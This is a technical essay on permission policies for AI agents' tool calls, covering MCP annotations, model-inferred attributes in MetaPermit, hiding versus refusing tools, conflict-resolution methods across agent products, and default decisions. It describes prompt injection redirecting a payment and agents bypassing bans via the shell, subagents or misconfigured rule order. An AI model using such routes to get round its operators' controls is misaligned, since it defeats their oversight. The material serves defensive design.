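That objection is stronger than the compromise suggests. Every annotation value that differs from the default makes a tool look safer. Setting destructiveHint to true doesn't change how a careful client behaves, because the client already had to assume the tool was destructive. Only annotations that remove a check change its behaviour, and a dishonest or careless author could get those wrong at the user's expense. A client that applies the defaults properly should therefore ignore the annotations of a server it doesn't trust, which loses it only some convenience.

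Model Context Protocol reports that most clients treat installing a server as the sign of trust and make no finer distinction. Many do not use the labels at all. Yao and colleagues traced how an ordinary MCP call is handled in the source code of 41 open-source applications and developer kits. In 39 of them, a destructive hint changed nothing, because those that prompt would have prompted anyway and the rest ignored it. Codex does use the labels, and prompts unless they describe the tool as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and confined to a closed domain. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, skips its usual prompt for tools marked read-only.

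### How often annotations are missing or wrong

Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, randomly selected 400 servers that users install on their own machines, of which 195 started. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no annotations. Servers annotated either every tool (72) or none (122), so in this sample a missing label reflected the developer's habits and gave no information about the tool. In a hand-picked set of reference and popular servers, only 41.5% of tools lacked annotations, which suggests that an administrator who judges by well-known servers will overestimate how often other servers annotate their tools.

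Labels appear more common on remote servers, but a single publisher inflates the figure. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) collected the labels of 98,291 tools and found at least one field on 74.0% of them. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four fields on every one. Without it, the share falls to 52.8%. Servers set destructiveHint, the field most relevant to a permission check, on 65.8% of all the tools, but mostly alongside a read-only label that makes it irrelevant. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveHint value that applies, and 3.1% are labeled destructive.

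Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones because they can let a harmful call through, whereas a missing label mostly leads to an unnecessary prompt if the client applies the defaults. Finding out how common wrong labels are requires reading the code. Yao and colleagues had two language models do this for a sample of servers from the official registry, with a third settling disagreements. The models judged 269 tools destructive, meaning that some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. The researchers calculated that even if every application asked before running any tool that lacked a safe label, the call would still run without approval in 5.4% of pairings between a destructive tool and an application. In those cases, the server had labelled the tool read-only or non-destructive and did not ask the user itself. When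 the researchers included destructive tools that their automatic search had missed, the figure rose to at least 10.6%.

Developers may have set some of those labels in good faith. The protocol contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a mail tool's developer could reasonably set destructiveHint to false because sending a message only adds one. Yao and colleagues count sending messages as destructive, so the same label is an error under their definition. The models also erred on the side of caution. In an audit of 60 tools, people disagreed with five of the models' "destructive" labels, for actions such as renaming a project.

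In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) compared tool annotations with a registry they built of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The registry sorts tools by how far a mistake can be undone, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They could translate the annotations of 481 tools into these classes, and 118 (24.5%) differed from the registry. If a policy required approval for R2 and above, 20 tools would run without approval based on their annotations but need it based on the registry. Ten of those 20 were annotated as read-only but classed as irreversible in the registry. Another 41 tools would need approval based on their annotations but not the registry.

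The registry is a weak standard for comparison, since it was drafted with AI help and its entries still have draft status. When Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving an AI model's suggestions in batches, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the registry, and nearly all the others were higher. The sample deliberately over-represented the middle classes, which are harder to judge, but the result still makes it hard to tell whether the annotations or the registry were wrong in the 118 cases. It also shows that the supposedly factual half of the two-step map can be contentious when the categories are fine-grained.

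### Categories that a model infers

A tool's author cannot know what the user has asked for. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model describe each proposed call in relation to the request, and leave the decision to fixed rules. The example they give is an agent that Alice asks to refund Bob's overpayment of $1,500. While looking through her transactions, it meets a note from an attacker, Eve, with instructions to send the $1,500 to Eve. A map from tools to categories puts both payments in the same place, because both use send_money. MetaPermit's model fills in five attributes for each call:

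| Attribute | Possible values | Question |
|---|---|---|
| intent_is_action | true, false | Does the user want something done, or only a conversation? |
| intent_clarity | clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Is the goal clear? |
| intent_risk | high, low | Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? |
| intent_tool_alignment | direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Does the tool serve the goal? |
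| intent_input_alignment | aligned, misaligned | Does the request justify the arguments? |

The policy engine then goes through nine rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. Deny if the user asked for no action.
2. Deny if the request is incomprehensible.
3. Deny if the tool is misaligned with the request.
4. Deny if the arguments are misaligned.
5. Deny if the request is ambiguous and the risk is high.
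6. Deny if the risk is high and the tool is only "supporting".
7. Allow any remaining low-risk call.
8. Allow if the request is clear and the tool is direct or a prerequisite.
9. Deny everything else.

For both payments, the model should report a clear request for action, high risk and a directly relevant tool. The payments differ in their arguments. Nothing in Alice's request justifies sending money to Eve's account, so rule 4 blocks that payment. The payment to Bob reaches rule 8, which allows it. If the engine cannot parse the model's output, it denies the call. After a denial, the agent receives the reason, so it can try again with the right recipient or go back to the user.

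The model defines the first two attributes from the user's request alone, so text planted in a transaction should not affect them. It also never issues a verdict, which makes mistakes easier to trace. An administrator can see, for example, that a bad payment went through because the model had marked its arguments as aligned. MetaPermit did well against prompt injection in its designers' tests, but the labels were unstable. Ma and colleagues ran each of 50 calls through the system 20 times with identical inputs. All five attributes were the same every time for only 6% of the calls. The final decision was the same every time for 42%, compared with 32% when the same model gave a verdict directly.

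An administrator needs classifications to be correct as well as stable, since a model can make the same mistake 20 times. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rules cannot check whether the attributes are correct. They gave the model 95 malicious calls with text telling it which attribute values would get the calls approved. The model lowered the risk rating in 16.8% of cases, although other attributes still blocked every call. The method also assumes that the tool's description is trustworthy. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) documents servers whose descriptions do not match their code, and neglected documentation alone can cause this. For example, a model that reads "returns a customer's invoices" cannot tell that the function also marks them as paid.

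A tool's author, the model or the administrator could label the tool, but each has a weakness. The author knows the code but not the company, and benefits when users see fewer prompts. The model sees the request, but its answers vary. The administrator knows what the company can tolerate but seldom has time to read 200 functions. The administrator can reasonably start from the authors' annotations and check only those that would remove a prompt, since a label that wrongly keeps a prompt does little harm. The model is better suited to judging whether a particular call fits the request, as an extra condition on calls that the categories would otherwise allow.

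### Four tools that fit badly

A web search can leak data because the query goes to another company, though most schemes would classify it as "read" because it changes nothing. If an injected instruction makes the office agent search for a customer's name and unpaid balance, the data leaves just as it would in an email. A fetch tool is worse, because the attacker can choose the address and read the data from the request. MetaPermit's prompt to its model gives browsing a web page as an example of a low-risk action, so detecting this kind of leak depends on the alignment attributes.

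Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs to see which calls various policies would have held for approval. Of the 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action, a rule that separated reads from writes would have stopped 18. A rule that also held outbound calls after the agent had read data, unless the destination was on an approved list, would have stopped all 29. Web retrieval accounted for all 11 additional attacks. Over 1,209 harmless runs, the second rule would have required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the first. The replay covers one model and a small, selected group of attacks, and no agent was interrupted during a live run. Even so, nine extra approvals are a small burden for stopping 11 more attacks.

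Reading a secret raises a different problem because the harm comes later. If files_read opens a file containing the billing system's key, nothing has changed and nothing has left the machine, but the key is now in the model's context, and any later call may send it off the machine. The tool's category doesn't help identify this risk, because the same function reads the price list. APort's pack for reading checks the argument instead and blocks paths that typically hold keys and credentials. The four MCP hints can't indicate this risk, although in March 2026 there were open proposals for a secretHint and for labels describing how sensitive a tool's data is.

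A database tool may read or delete data depending on its one argument. GitLab's scheme gives each tool one class, so this tool would have to be classed as "delete", and users would have to approve even harmless queries. Waghmare and Sufi class each tool by the worst thing it can do, then let narrow rules lower the class for particular arguments. A file-editing tool run in preview mode, for instance, gets a lower class than a real edit. As with shell commands, such a rule has to match a form known to be safe. Checking that a query begins with the read keyword SELECT is not enough, because the query can still call a function that changes data.

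An argument like this is easy to miss. An AI suggestion in Sufi's review rated a tool that searches a web page as having no effect, overlooking an option that writes the results to a file. For tools with a separate "action" field, OpenClaw lets an administrator list the permitted actions and removes the others from the schema shown to the model. This was too coarse for its scheduling tool, where the same "add" action can create a reminder for the agent or a job that runs a command, so OpenClaw needed another setting to forbid the commands. It is cleaner for the tool's author to split such a tool. One of the SQLite servers in the registry offers read_query and write_query separately, so a map keyed by tool name can treat them differently.

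A mail tool's class depends heavily on the scheme. Under GitLab's definitions, mail_send creates something, so it is a write, in the same class as correcting a typo in a draft. APort treats it as messaging and counts the messages. In the MCP annotations it can be both non-destructive and open-world, so a client that checks only destructiveHint might let it run. Waghmare and Sufi are concerned with disclosure, and put delivery to outsiders in R4 (irreversible) because deleting the sent copy doesn't erase what the recipient has learned.

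### Effect, reversibility or destination

Categories based on effect are the easiest to assign. Someone who looks at a tool's code can usually tell whether it reads, writes or deletes data, and the answer does not depend on who installed it. In the study by Yao and colleagues, two models from different companies agreed on 89% of tools when judging whether each was destructive. But a tool's effect is an imperfect guide to the harm it can do. Reading a price list and reading a file of secret keys both count as "read", and saving a draft and sending a letter both count as "write".

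The argument for reversibility starts from what approval is for. A person's attention is scarce, and it does the most good before a mistake that nobody can fix afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi suggest these classes and defaults:

| Class | Condition | Suggested default |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | no change outside the agent | act |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | act, then notify |
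| R2 | a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent, at limited cost | ask, or act within an approved budget |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask each time |
| R4 | nothing can recall or make up for the effect | never act alone |

This separates writes that GitLab's scheme would group together. Editing a file with a saved copy is R1. The office agent's refund is probably R3, since getting the money back depends on the customer. But whether an action can be reversed depends on the deployment and the moment, so a label fixed in advance can easily be wrong. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file also erased whatever a colleague had written since the agent's edit. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain form in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Because an R1 label depends on the backup,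 their design withdraws the label for a call if the copy cannot be saved first. Reversible actions can also do serious harm before anyone reverses them, as when an agent switches off a customer's account for a weekend.

Destination matters most when the threat is data theft. Model Context Protocol cites the "lethal trifecta" described by the developer Simon Willison, in which an agent is open to data theft when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside. The office agent has all three, through files_read, a supplier's document and mail_send. None of these is alarming by itself, so the decision has to take into account the state of the session as well as the labels. Labels for destination also need a defined boundary, since "external" may mean outside the machine or outside the company's network. Sorting by destination doesn't protect against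 local damage, such as a command that wipes the agent's own disk.

These criteria measure different things, and combining them into one list of categories loses information needed to decide what to permit. For most companies, the best starting point is probably to give each tool two labels, one for its effect and one for whether data can leave, and to consider reversibility only where somebody has tested the backup. With 200 tools, that means assigning 400 labels correctly and making eight decisions, one for each combination of four effects and two destinations. The office agent could then read freely, and even call billing_export_all, but would need approval to use mail_send afterwards.

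## Forbidding a tool, and settling conflicts between rules

A company wants to ban some tools outright instead of prompting for approval, because nobody would ever approve the call. Suppose the small company decides that its office agent may look up invoices but must never issue refunds. The harness can either leave billing_refund out of the list of tools it sends to the model, or list it and refuse every call. Both bans block refunds, but only the second lets the model know that the tool exists. The syntax of the rule often determines which ban its author gets.

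### Hidden tools and refused calls

In Claude Code, a deny rule for a whole tool hides it from the model. Bash, Bash(*), and globs over tool names such as mcp__* all do this. A deny rule for some uses of a tool, such as Bash(rm *), leaves the tool visible because the model can still use it for other commands. Claude Code refuses the matching calls when the model makes them. Anthropic lists one exception, the EndConversation tool, which a deny rule can't remove while any other tool remains.

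Gemini CLI uses nearly the same test. According to Google, a deny rule without an argument pattern hides the tool from the model, while a deny rule with a pattern blocks only matching calls. A ban on shell commands that begin with "rm -rf" counts as a rule with a pattern, so the model can still see the shell tool.

GitLab's rules cover whole tools, and its "Always Deny" mode always hides a denied tool. But GitLab warns that the rules don't affect agents in CI/CD runners, the machines that run automated builds and tests. The runner's own permissions apply there instead, so an administrator who denies a tool still has to restrict the runner.

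Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent for the terminal, has a separate option for each kind of ban:

| Product | How to hide a tool | How to refuse calls to a visible tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny the whole tool, as in Bash | deny some uses, as in Bash(rm *) |
| Gemini CLI | deny without an argument pattern | deny with an argument pattern |
| GitLab | "Always Deny" | no such rule |
| Copilot CLI | --excluded-tools | --deny-tool |

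The main reason to hide a tool is efficiency. According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, a model that can see a forbidden tool may waste an exchange by trying to use it and being refused. Google says that hiding a tool also saves space in the context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once) and is more secure. The security gain is probably small if the harness would have refused the call anyway.

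Hiding a tool also has a drawback. A refusal can give the model a reason, but a missing tool comes with no explanation. If a customer is owed money and the office agent has no refund tool, the model can't tell whether the company forbids refunds or never set them up. It may then use its shell to look for another way to make the payment.

Some systems give the model more of a reason than others. In Gemini CLI, the rule's author can attach a message that goes to both the model and the user, such as "Refunds go through the accounts team". Codex may include a rule's justification in the rejection message, and OpenAI recommends using the justification to suggest an alternative, such as "use rg" in a rule against grep, an older search program. Docker Agent, a program for building and running agents, returns an error to the agent, according to Docker's *Permissions*. In GitLab, an agent whose plan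 needs a hidden tool gets an error that attributes the tool's absence to governance policy. If the user rejects a call, the agent receives a rejection signal and may stop or try something else.

A bare error is the worst of these because it doesn't show whether the tool is broken, the arguments were wrong or the action is forbidden, and the model may try again in case it was one of the first two. A message that gives an approved alternative should lead to fewer improvised workarounds. But the message is only text, like Agentao's instruction not to try the same thing by other means, and a model influenced by an injected instruction may ignore it.

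A harness that hides a forbidden tool from the model still needs to refuse calls to it. Model providers save money by reusing their earlier processing of a conversation as long as the start of each request stays the same, and the tool definitions are near the start. If the harness removes a definition mid-session, the provider has to process the whole conversation again. For this reason, when a user adds a deny rule for a whole tool mid-session, Claude Code blocks calls to it immediately but, in its default setup on supported models, leaves the definitions in the request unchanged. This relies on a feature called tool search. Anthropic says that if tool search is off, Claude Code does remove the definition and the next turn costs more. In the default case, the model's input may still include a tool it can't use, and only the refusal enforces the ban. A model could also try to call a tool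 whose definition it was never given, if a document mentions the tool's name.

The harness must also filter the list after it has added every tool. GitLab's advisory *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (April 2026) reports that, before version 2026.4.20, OpenClaw could add some tools after its policy filter had run, so tools that the policy denied could stay available.

### Forbidding an effect

If the company denies mail_send, its agent can still send email by running a mail program from the shell. The deny rule works as written, but it blocks only one tool, and the company wanted to stop the agent from sending email by any means.

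OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* warns that the policy filters tools by name and doesn't inspect what a command does once exec, the shell tool, is running. An agent denied the tools that write and edit files can still change files if it has exec. To make the agent read-only, the administrator also has to deny the group of tools that run commands, or use a sandbox that blocks writing.

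Two tools may also do nearly the same thing. According to OpenClaw, an allow rule for `write` also enables `apply_patch`, a second tool for changing files, on models that support it, but a deny rule for `write` does not block `apply_patch`. The reverse would be safer, because someone who forgets about `apply_patch` when writing either kind of rule will permit more than they intended.

Claude Code's rules for files come closer to covering an effect. An Edit rule applies to every built-in tool that edits files, and a Read deny rule for a path also stops the Edit and Write tools from changing it. The Read rule doesn't cover NotebookEdit, the tool for editing notebooks, so a path that nothing should change needs an Edit deny rule too. Whoever writes the rules has to know which names cover more than one tool. Claude Code accepts a deny rule such as Grep(docs/**), for example, but only Read(docs/**)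 stops the Grep tool from searching the docs directory. In OpenCode, rules refer to actions instead of tools, and the single action "edit" covers the edit, write and patch tools, so nobody has to remember all three names.

An agent can also get around a ban by delegating. OpenCode lets an agent start helper agents, called subagents, and a custom subagent runs with its own permissions instead of a subset of its parent's. An agent that may not use the shell could therefore hand the job to a subagent that may. Whoever writes the policy can prevent this by also denying the subagent action, or by allowing only subagents with equally strict rules.

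To forbid refunds and not just the billing_refund tool, the company would have to check which of the office agent's tools could move money. These are billing_refund and, if the agent can find a key, the shell. A deny rule blocks billing_refund. For the shell, a read-only key is more dependable than any list of forbidden commands.

### Five ways to settle a conflict

The company's next problem is that a broad ban and a narrow permission can both match the same call. Suppose it writes these three rules, in this order:

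| Rule | Priority |
|---|---|
| deny billing_* | 100 |
| allow billing_get_* | 200 |
| ask * | 10 |

The agent then calls billing_get_invoice. All three rules match, and the result depends on the method the framework uses to choose between them:

| Method | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides: any matching deny rule wins | deny billing_* | deny |
| First match: the earliest matching rule wins | deny billing_* | deny |
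| Last match: the latest matching rule wins | ask * | ask |
| Highest priority: the matching rule with the largest number wins | allow billing_get_* | allow |
| Most specific: the matching rule that covers the fewest calls wins | allow billing_get_* | allow |

The same three lines can produce any possible decision, depending on the product. An administrator who copies a policy from one product to another, or who writes rules for a new product after using a different one, can easily get the wrong decision.

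Deny-overrides and first match agree here only because the ban is at the top. If the company moved the allow rule above it, first match would let the lookup run, but deny-overrides would still refuse it. Last match works worse with this order because the final rule matches everything. The two rules above it never take effect, so even a call to billing_refund leads to a prompt instead of a refusal.

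OpenCode applies the last matching rule and advises putting broad rules first and exceptions later. The company would therefore write "ask *", then "deny billing_*", then "allow billing_get_*". The lookup would run, refunds and exports would fail, and any other tool would need approval, which is probably what the company wanted. If the first matching rule applied instead, the same order would require approval for every tool.

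OpenCode's built-in rules for reading files show how letting the last matching rule win makes exceptions easy to write. The rules first allow every file, then require the agent to ask before reading files whose names end in .env or contain ".env.", which often hold passwords and keys. The last rule allows .env.example, which is normally a harmless template, so an exception to an exception takes only one line. If the strictest match won instead, the agent would have to ask before reading the template.

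First match suits a policy written as a procedure to be read from top to bottom, like the nine rules in MetaPermit. Under highest priority, which Gemini CLI uses, the order of rules in a file doesn't matter, but the author has to keep track of the priority numbers. To see whether a rule at priority 100 ever takes effect, a reader must look for every higher-priority rule that could match the same call, including rules in other files.

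Choosing the most specific rule is intuitive, but "most specific" can be hard to define. Every name that matches `billing_get_*` also matches `billing_*`, so the first pattern is narrower. But `billing_*` and `*_invoice` both match `billing_get_invoice`, and neither pattern contains the other, so the framework needs another rule to choose between them.

Perhaps for this reason, products that speak of specific rules tend to mean something else. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a library for checking agents' tool calls, offers a choice of four strategies:

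| Strategy | What wins | Result for the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| DenyOverrides | any matching deny rule | deny |
| AllowOverrides | any matching allow rule | allow |
| PriorityFirstMatch | the highest priority | allow |
| MostSpecificWins | a rule for one agent over a rule for the tenant (the customer organisation), and that over a global rule | scope cannot separate the three rules |

In the toolkit, how specific a rule is depends on whom it applies to, not on how broad its pattern is. If the company had written all three rules for the same agent, they would be equally specific.

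Microsoft recommends keeping rules in a version-controlled file, separate from the program's code, so that people can review them. But in its example the developer sets the strategy in the code. The same file could forbid the invoice lookup in one program and allow it in another, and a reviewer who saw only the file couldn't tell which. It would be better to state the strategy next to the rules.

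AWS's gateway avoids the choice by fixing the method in its policy language. The language, Cedar, has two kinds of rule, permit and forbid. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, a request goes through if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does:

allowed = (some permit matches) and (no forbid matches)

This is deny-overrides with refusal by default. Cedar could express the first two of the company's three rules, and it would refuse the lookup. It can't express the third because it has no "ask", so a company that wants a person to approve some calls has to arrange that outside Cedar.

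Permit rules in Cedar add up, so a condition in one rule does not limit what another rule allows. AWS gives an example in which a user called refund-agent may process refunds below $500. If a colleague later adds a permit rule for refunds with no condition, a refund of $700 matches that second rule and goes through. To make $500 a real ceiling, the author has to write a forbid rule for larger amounts. AWS also lets a company log its rules' decisions without enforcing them, and checking that log for refunds above the intended limit would be sensible before relying on either rule.

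### Ask against allow

Most of these products agree that a deny rule beats the others, but not on what happens when an ask rule and an allow rule both match. Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems, puts allow ahead of ask, and so does Docker Agent:

| Product | Order of strength | Ask and allow both match |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | deny, ask, allow | asks |
| Codex | forbidden, prompt, allow | asks |
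| Azure SRE Agent | deny, allow, ask | allows |
| Docker Agent | deny, allow, ask | allows |

Each order makes one kind of exception easy and the other impossible. Suppose the company allows billing_* but requires approval for billing_refund. Claude Code looks up invoices without asking and stops for approval before a refund, as intended. Docker Agent issues the refund without asking, because the broad allow rule also matches it. Docker says to narrow or remove the allow rule in such cases.

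If the company requires approval for billing_* but allows billing_get_invoice, Docker Agent runs billing_get_invoice without asking and asks for approval before using any other tool on the server. Claude Code asks for approval before running billing_get_invoice too, so the allow rule has no effect.

Microsoft puts allow first so that a user can skip approval for a tool they have already checked. For example, an engineer dealing with an outage can allow one command for one conversation. This is convenient, but the engineer may not be the person who decided that the command needed approval. The other order also makes mistakes less harmful, because they result in an unnecessary prompt instead of an unreviewed payment.

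GitLab's developers have proposed a permissions file for individual users that would apply ask rules before allow rules, as Claude Code does. In the example in GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a developer allows every command of npm, a JavaScript package manager, but still wants a prompt before "npm publish", which releases a package to others. If allow rules came first, that prompt would never appear.

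An ask rule may not produce a prompt even when it takes precedence over other rules. Azure SRE Agent approves such calls automatically in Autonomous mode. In Docker Agent, ask rules from configuration files are overridden when the user has picked any mode but the strictest, though ask rules that the user sets within a session always prompt. According to Anthropic, Claude Code follows ask rules even in the mode that otherwise skips prompts. The main exception is sandboxed shell commands, which by default run without a prompt even if an ask rule covers the whole Bash tool. Ask rules for particular commands, such as Bash(git push *), still apply to them.

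### Rules from administrators, users and projects

So far, one person has written all the company's rules. In a larger organisation, an administrator writes some, each employee adds others, and a software project may include its own in a file that everyone working on it downloads. A framework also has to settle conflicts between these layers, either by applying the strictest rule or by ranking the layers and applying the rule from the higher one.

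Claude Code combines the rules from all layers. A deny rule in any layer blocks the call, so an employee can't undo an administrator's ban, and a project can't undo an employee's. A project's deny and ask rules apply immediately, since they only restrict the agent, but its allow rules apply only after the user says they trust the folder. Otherwise, someone could publish a repository whose settings file let the agent run any command on the machine of anyone who opened it. An administrator can also make the organisation's settings the only source of rules.

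GitLab lets a project's maintainers override the rules of the group it belongs to, but only with a rule that is equally strict or stricter. OpenClaw passes tools through a series of filters, from the global policy down to the policy for a subagent. According to OpenClaw, no level can restore a tool that an earlier one denied. Within a level, however, a more specific setting may replace a general one instead of adding to it. For example, OpenClaw can restrict tools according to who sent the message. If an agent has its own entry for that sender, that entry, even an empty one, replaces the global entry, and the global restriction on that sender no longer applies.

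Combining layers of rules also protects an ask rule only if ask overrides allow. Docker Agent merges the user's rules with those that come with an agent, and the agent's author may be a stranger, since users can load agents from a web address. If the user's settings say "ask" for write_file and the downloaded agent's settings say "allow", the allow rule takes effect. In Azure SRE Agent, only an administrator can write ask and deny rules, but any user can cancel the administrator's ask rule by adding an allow rule to a conversation. An administrator who requires approval without exceptions needs a hook, since an "ask" from a hook overrides all the rules.

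Gemini CLI ranks its layers, which Google calls tiers. The rule's author picks a priority from 0 to 999, and the policy engine computes:

final priority = tier base + (priority ÷ 1000)

| Tier | Base | A rule with priority 100 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Default (built in) | 1 | 1.100 |
| Extension | 2 | 2.100 |
| Workspace (the project) | 3 | 3.100, but this tier is currently disabled |
| User | 4 | 4.100 |
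| Admin | 5 | 5.100 |

The highest fraction is 0.999, so no rule can climb into the tier above. An administrator's rule with priority 20 has a final priority of 5.020 and beats a user's rule with priority 999, which reaches only 4.999. (The worked examples in Google's documentation put user and admin rules one tier lower than its own table does, but the ranking comes out the same.)

Ranking protects an administrator's bans as well as combining does, but it also protects the administrator's permissions. Suppose an administrator allows every tool on the billing server, and a cautious employee denies billing_refund at priority 999. The refund still runs in Gemini CLI, but not in Claude Code. Administrators rarely have a good reason to stop employees from being stricter with their own agents, so an administrator using Gemini CLI would do well to write mostly deny and ask rules and leave allow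 rules to the users.

Gemini CLI's workspace tier is disabled, so a deny rule in a project's policy folder has no effect. A user can load a policy file into the admin tier with a command-line flag, but Gemini CLI ignores the flag if the system folder for admin policies already contains a policy file. An organisation can therefore reserve this top tier for its own policies by putting at least one file in that folder.

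OpenCode appends an agent's own rules to the global ones, and the last matching rule wins, so an agent's allow rule can override a global ban. This is convenient for one person configuring several agents, but it lets whoever writes an agent's definition undo a restriction meant for every agent.

Some products also have a mechanism that can override the rules in every layer. In Azure SRE Agent, a hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny, although only administrators can create hooks and the software logs every override. A Claude Code hook can't do this, but a mod, an add-on that can answer permission checks, sometimes can. A mod can approve a denied call if the machine has no managed settings and the user isn't logged in through a Team or Enterprise account. Otherwise, the deny rule holds by default. A private user who relies on a ban therefore has to trust the mods they install.

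### The case for deny-overrides, and its price

If allow counts as 0, ask as 1 and deny as 2, Claude Code's decision is the highest value among the rules that match the call. In the worked example the values are 2, 0 and 1, so the decision is deny.

A maximum doesn't depend on the order of the numbers or on how they are grouped. An administrator can merge five files in any sequence and get the same policy, and nobody has to work out whether a rule on line 40 cancels one on line 12. Adding a number can raise the maximum but never lower it, so an administrator can weaken a ban only by changing the ban itself. Each of the other methods lets a single new rule undo a ban. The new rule goes above the ban under first match and below it under last match, and under the remaining two methods it needs a larger number or a narrower pattern. Docker Agent and Azure SRE Agent keep these advantages for their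 deny rules, but they give ask the lowest number and allow the middle one, so an added allow rule can remove a prompt.

This matters more for agents than for most software, because users add to the policy while they work. Every "don't ask again" can become a new allow rule, made quickly by someone who wants to get on with the task. In OpenCode, the saved rule may be broader than what the user saw, and for several tools the proposed pattern covers every use of the tool. If these approvals counted as ordinary rules at the end of the list, last match would let them override any ban. OpenCode prevents this by never letting a saved approval override a configured deny. It also applies the strictest result when one operation, such as a patch, touches several files. Both safeguards apply deny-overrides within a last-match system, in the places where last match would be most dangerous.

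The drawback is that a broad ban can have no exceptions. In Anthropic's example, a rule denies every command of aws, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services. This also blocks "aws s3 ls", which only lists stored files, and adding an allow rule for that command doesn't unblock it. It is easy, however, to make an exception to a broad allow rule. GitHub shows how to allow every git command except "git push" by adding a deny rule for that command.

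The company wants to stop the office agent from using anything on the billing server except the invoice lookup. Under deny-overrides it can't write "deny billing_*", because that would block the lookup too, and no allow rule could restore it. The company might instead deny only billing_refund by name, but this narrower ban won't cover billing_export_all when the supplier adds it later.

If the rule language is expressive enough, the author can work around this by writing the exception into the ban's own condition. A Cedar rule, for example, can forbid every billing action except the lookup. In Claude Code, a hook can refuse all calls to the billing server except those to billing_get_invoice. With either method, other people's rules still can't override the ban, but a hook is a program that somebody has to write and maintain.

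Claude Code also allows limited exceptions for file paths. In a list of deny rules, a pattern that begins with an exclamation mark exempts files from the bans listed before it. If Read(*.env) comes first and Read(!sample.env) second, the ban covers every file ending in .env except sample.env. In the opposite order, the exception has no effect. An exception applies only to rules from the same source, so a line in a project's settings can't cancel an administrator's ban. An exception also can't unblock a file inside a directory that another rule blocks as a whole.

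This division seems right for tools as well as files. Ordered rules or priorities are fine within one person's list, where exceptions do little harm because whoever wrote the exception also wrote the ban and presumably knows why it is there. Deny-overrides, under which the strictest rule wins, should settle conflicts between different people's lists, because an administrator can't foresee what every employee, project and downloaded agent will add.

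The small company has a simpler option if its framework refuses calls that no rule matches. It can allow billing_get_invoice by its full name and write no ban for the billing server, because the default will refuse refunds, exports and any tools the supplier adds later.

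## Tools that no rule covers: allow, refuse or ask

Not every framework refuses calls that no rule matches. A framework's default decision is the outcome it applies to such calls. If the small company's rules name only billing_get_invoice and billing_refund, the default determines whether its office agent can use billing_export_all from the day the supplier adds it.

### Unmapped tools and unmatched arguments

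A tool is unmapped if no rule in the policy has a name or server condition that accepts it, and nobody has assigned it to a category. The arguments don't matter, so at the small company, billing_export_all is unmapped whatever the agent sends.

If the company's $50 rule is its only rule about refunds, an $80 refund reveals a different gap. The refund tool is mapped, since a rule names it, but no rule matches this call. Whoever set the limit didn't specify what should happen above it.

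Inspect, UK AISI's framework, rejects a tool call if no policy entry applies to it, whether because no entry names the tool or because the call doesn't fit the argument patterns of the entries that do. If one entry's patterns don't fit, Inspect tries the later entries before rejecting the call.

APort's plugin for OpenClaw treats unlisted shell commands and unmapped tools in opposite ways. If the owner's passport lists allowed shell commands, the plugin refuses any command that doesn't match one of them. The browser and the scheduling tool have no pack, so by default the plugin allows every call to them. An agent that can't download a page with an unlisted shell command can therefore open the same page in its browser. If the owner sets the mapExecToPolicy option to false, the shell tool, exec, also becomes unmapped, and every shell command runs by default.

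The second gap is worse than it looks if the framework allows whatever its rules don't match. The company's $50 rule would then have no effect, because the rule allows a $30 refund and the default allows an $80 one. In such a framework, allow rules are useful only as exceptions to a broader rule that denies calls or asks for approval. To enforce the limit, the company needs a rule that denies larger refunds or asks for approval.

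A policy can also end with a catch-all rule that matches every tool, so technically no tool is unmapped. But the catch-all does the same job as a default decision, since both apply to tools such as billing_export_all without the policy's author having to consider them individually. A comparison should therefore group the two together.

### What frameworks do when nothing matches

Amazon's gateway has one of the strictest defaults. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a policy engine with no policies denies everything. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lets the policy's author choose the default by setting a field called default_action. The sample policy that baeke.info (2026) describes sets it to "allow" and adds deny rules for the four tools that change files. The sample's author suggests "deny" for production, because under "allow" a new tool added by a harness update could run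 by accident.

| Framework | Result when nothing matches | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's Inspect | reject | a final entry for every tool |
| AWS's AgentCore | deny | a permit rule |
| OpenCode V2 | ask | the rules that come with each agent |
| OpenCode V1 | allow, for most tools | a rule for * |
| GitLab | "Always Allow", according to the documentation | a code change, described below |
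| APort's OpenClaw plugin | allow | setting allowUnmappedTools to false |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | depends on the permission mode | choosing another mode |
| Docker Agent | depends on the safety mode and the kind of call | choosing another mode |
| Microsoft's toolkit | the author's choice | default_action |

Smaller libraries vary just as much. TanStack, a maker of JavaScript libraries, lets whoever writes a sandbox policy set the default, while ai-tool-guard, a library that checks tool calls, allows a call when no rule matches.

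For several of these products, the result in the table differs from what a new user gets. OpenCode V2 asks when no rule matches, but the built-in rules for its "build" agent allow most actions, so a new user of that agent will seldom reach that fallback. The "explore" agent comes with rules that deny everything except reading, searching and fetching web pages. To know how OpenCode will treat a new tool, an administrator has to read the chosen agent's rules as well as the general fallback.

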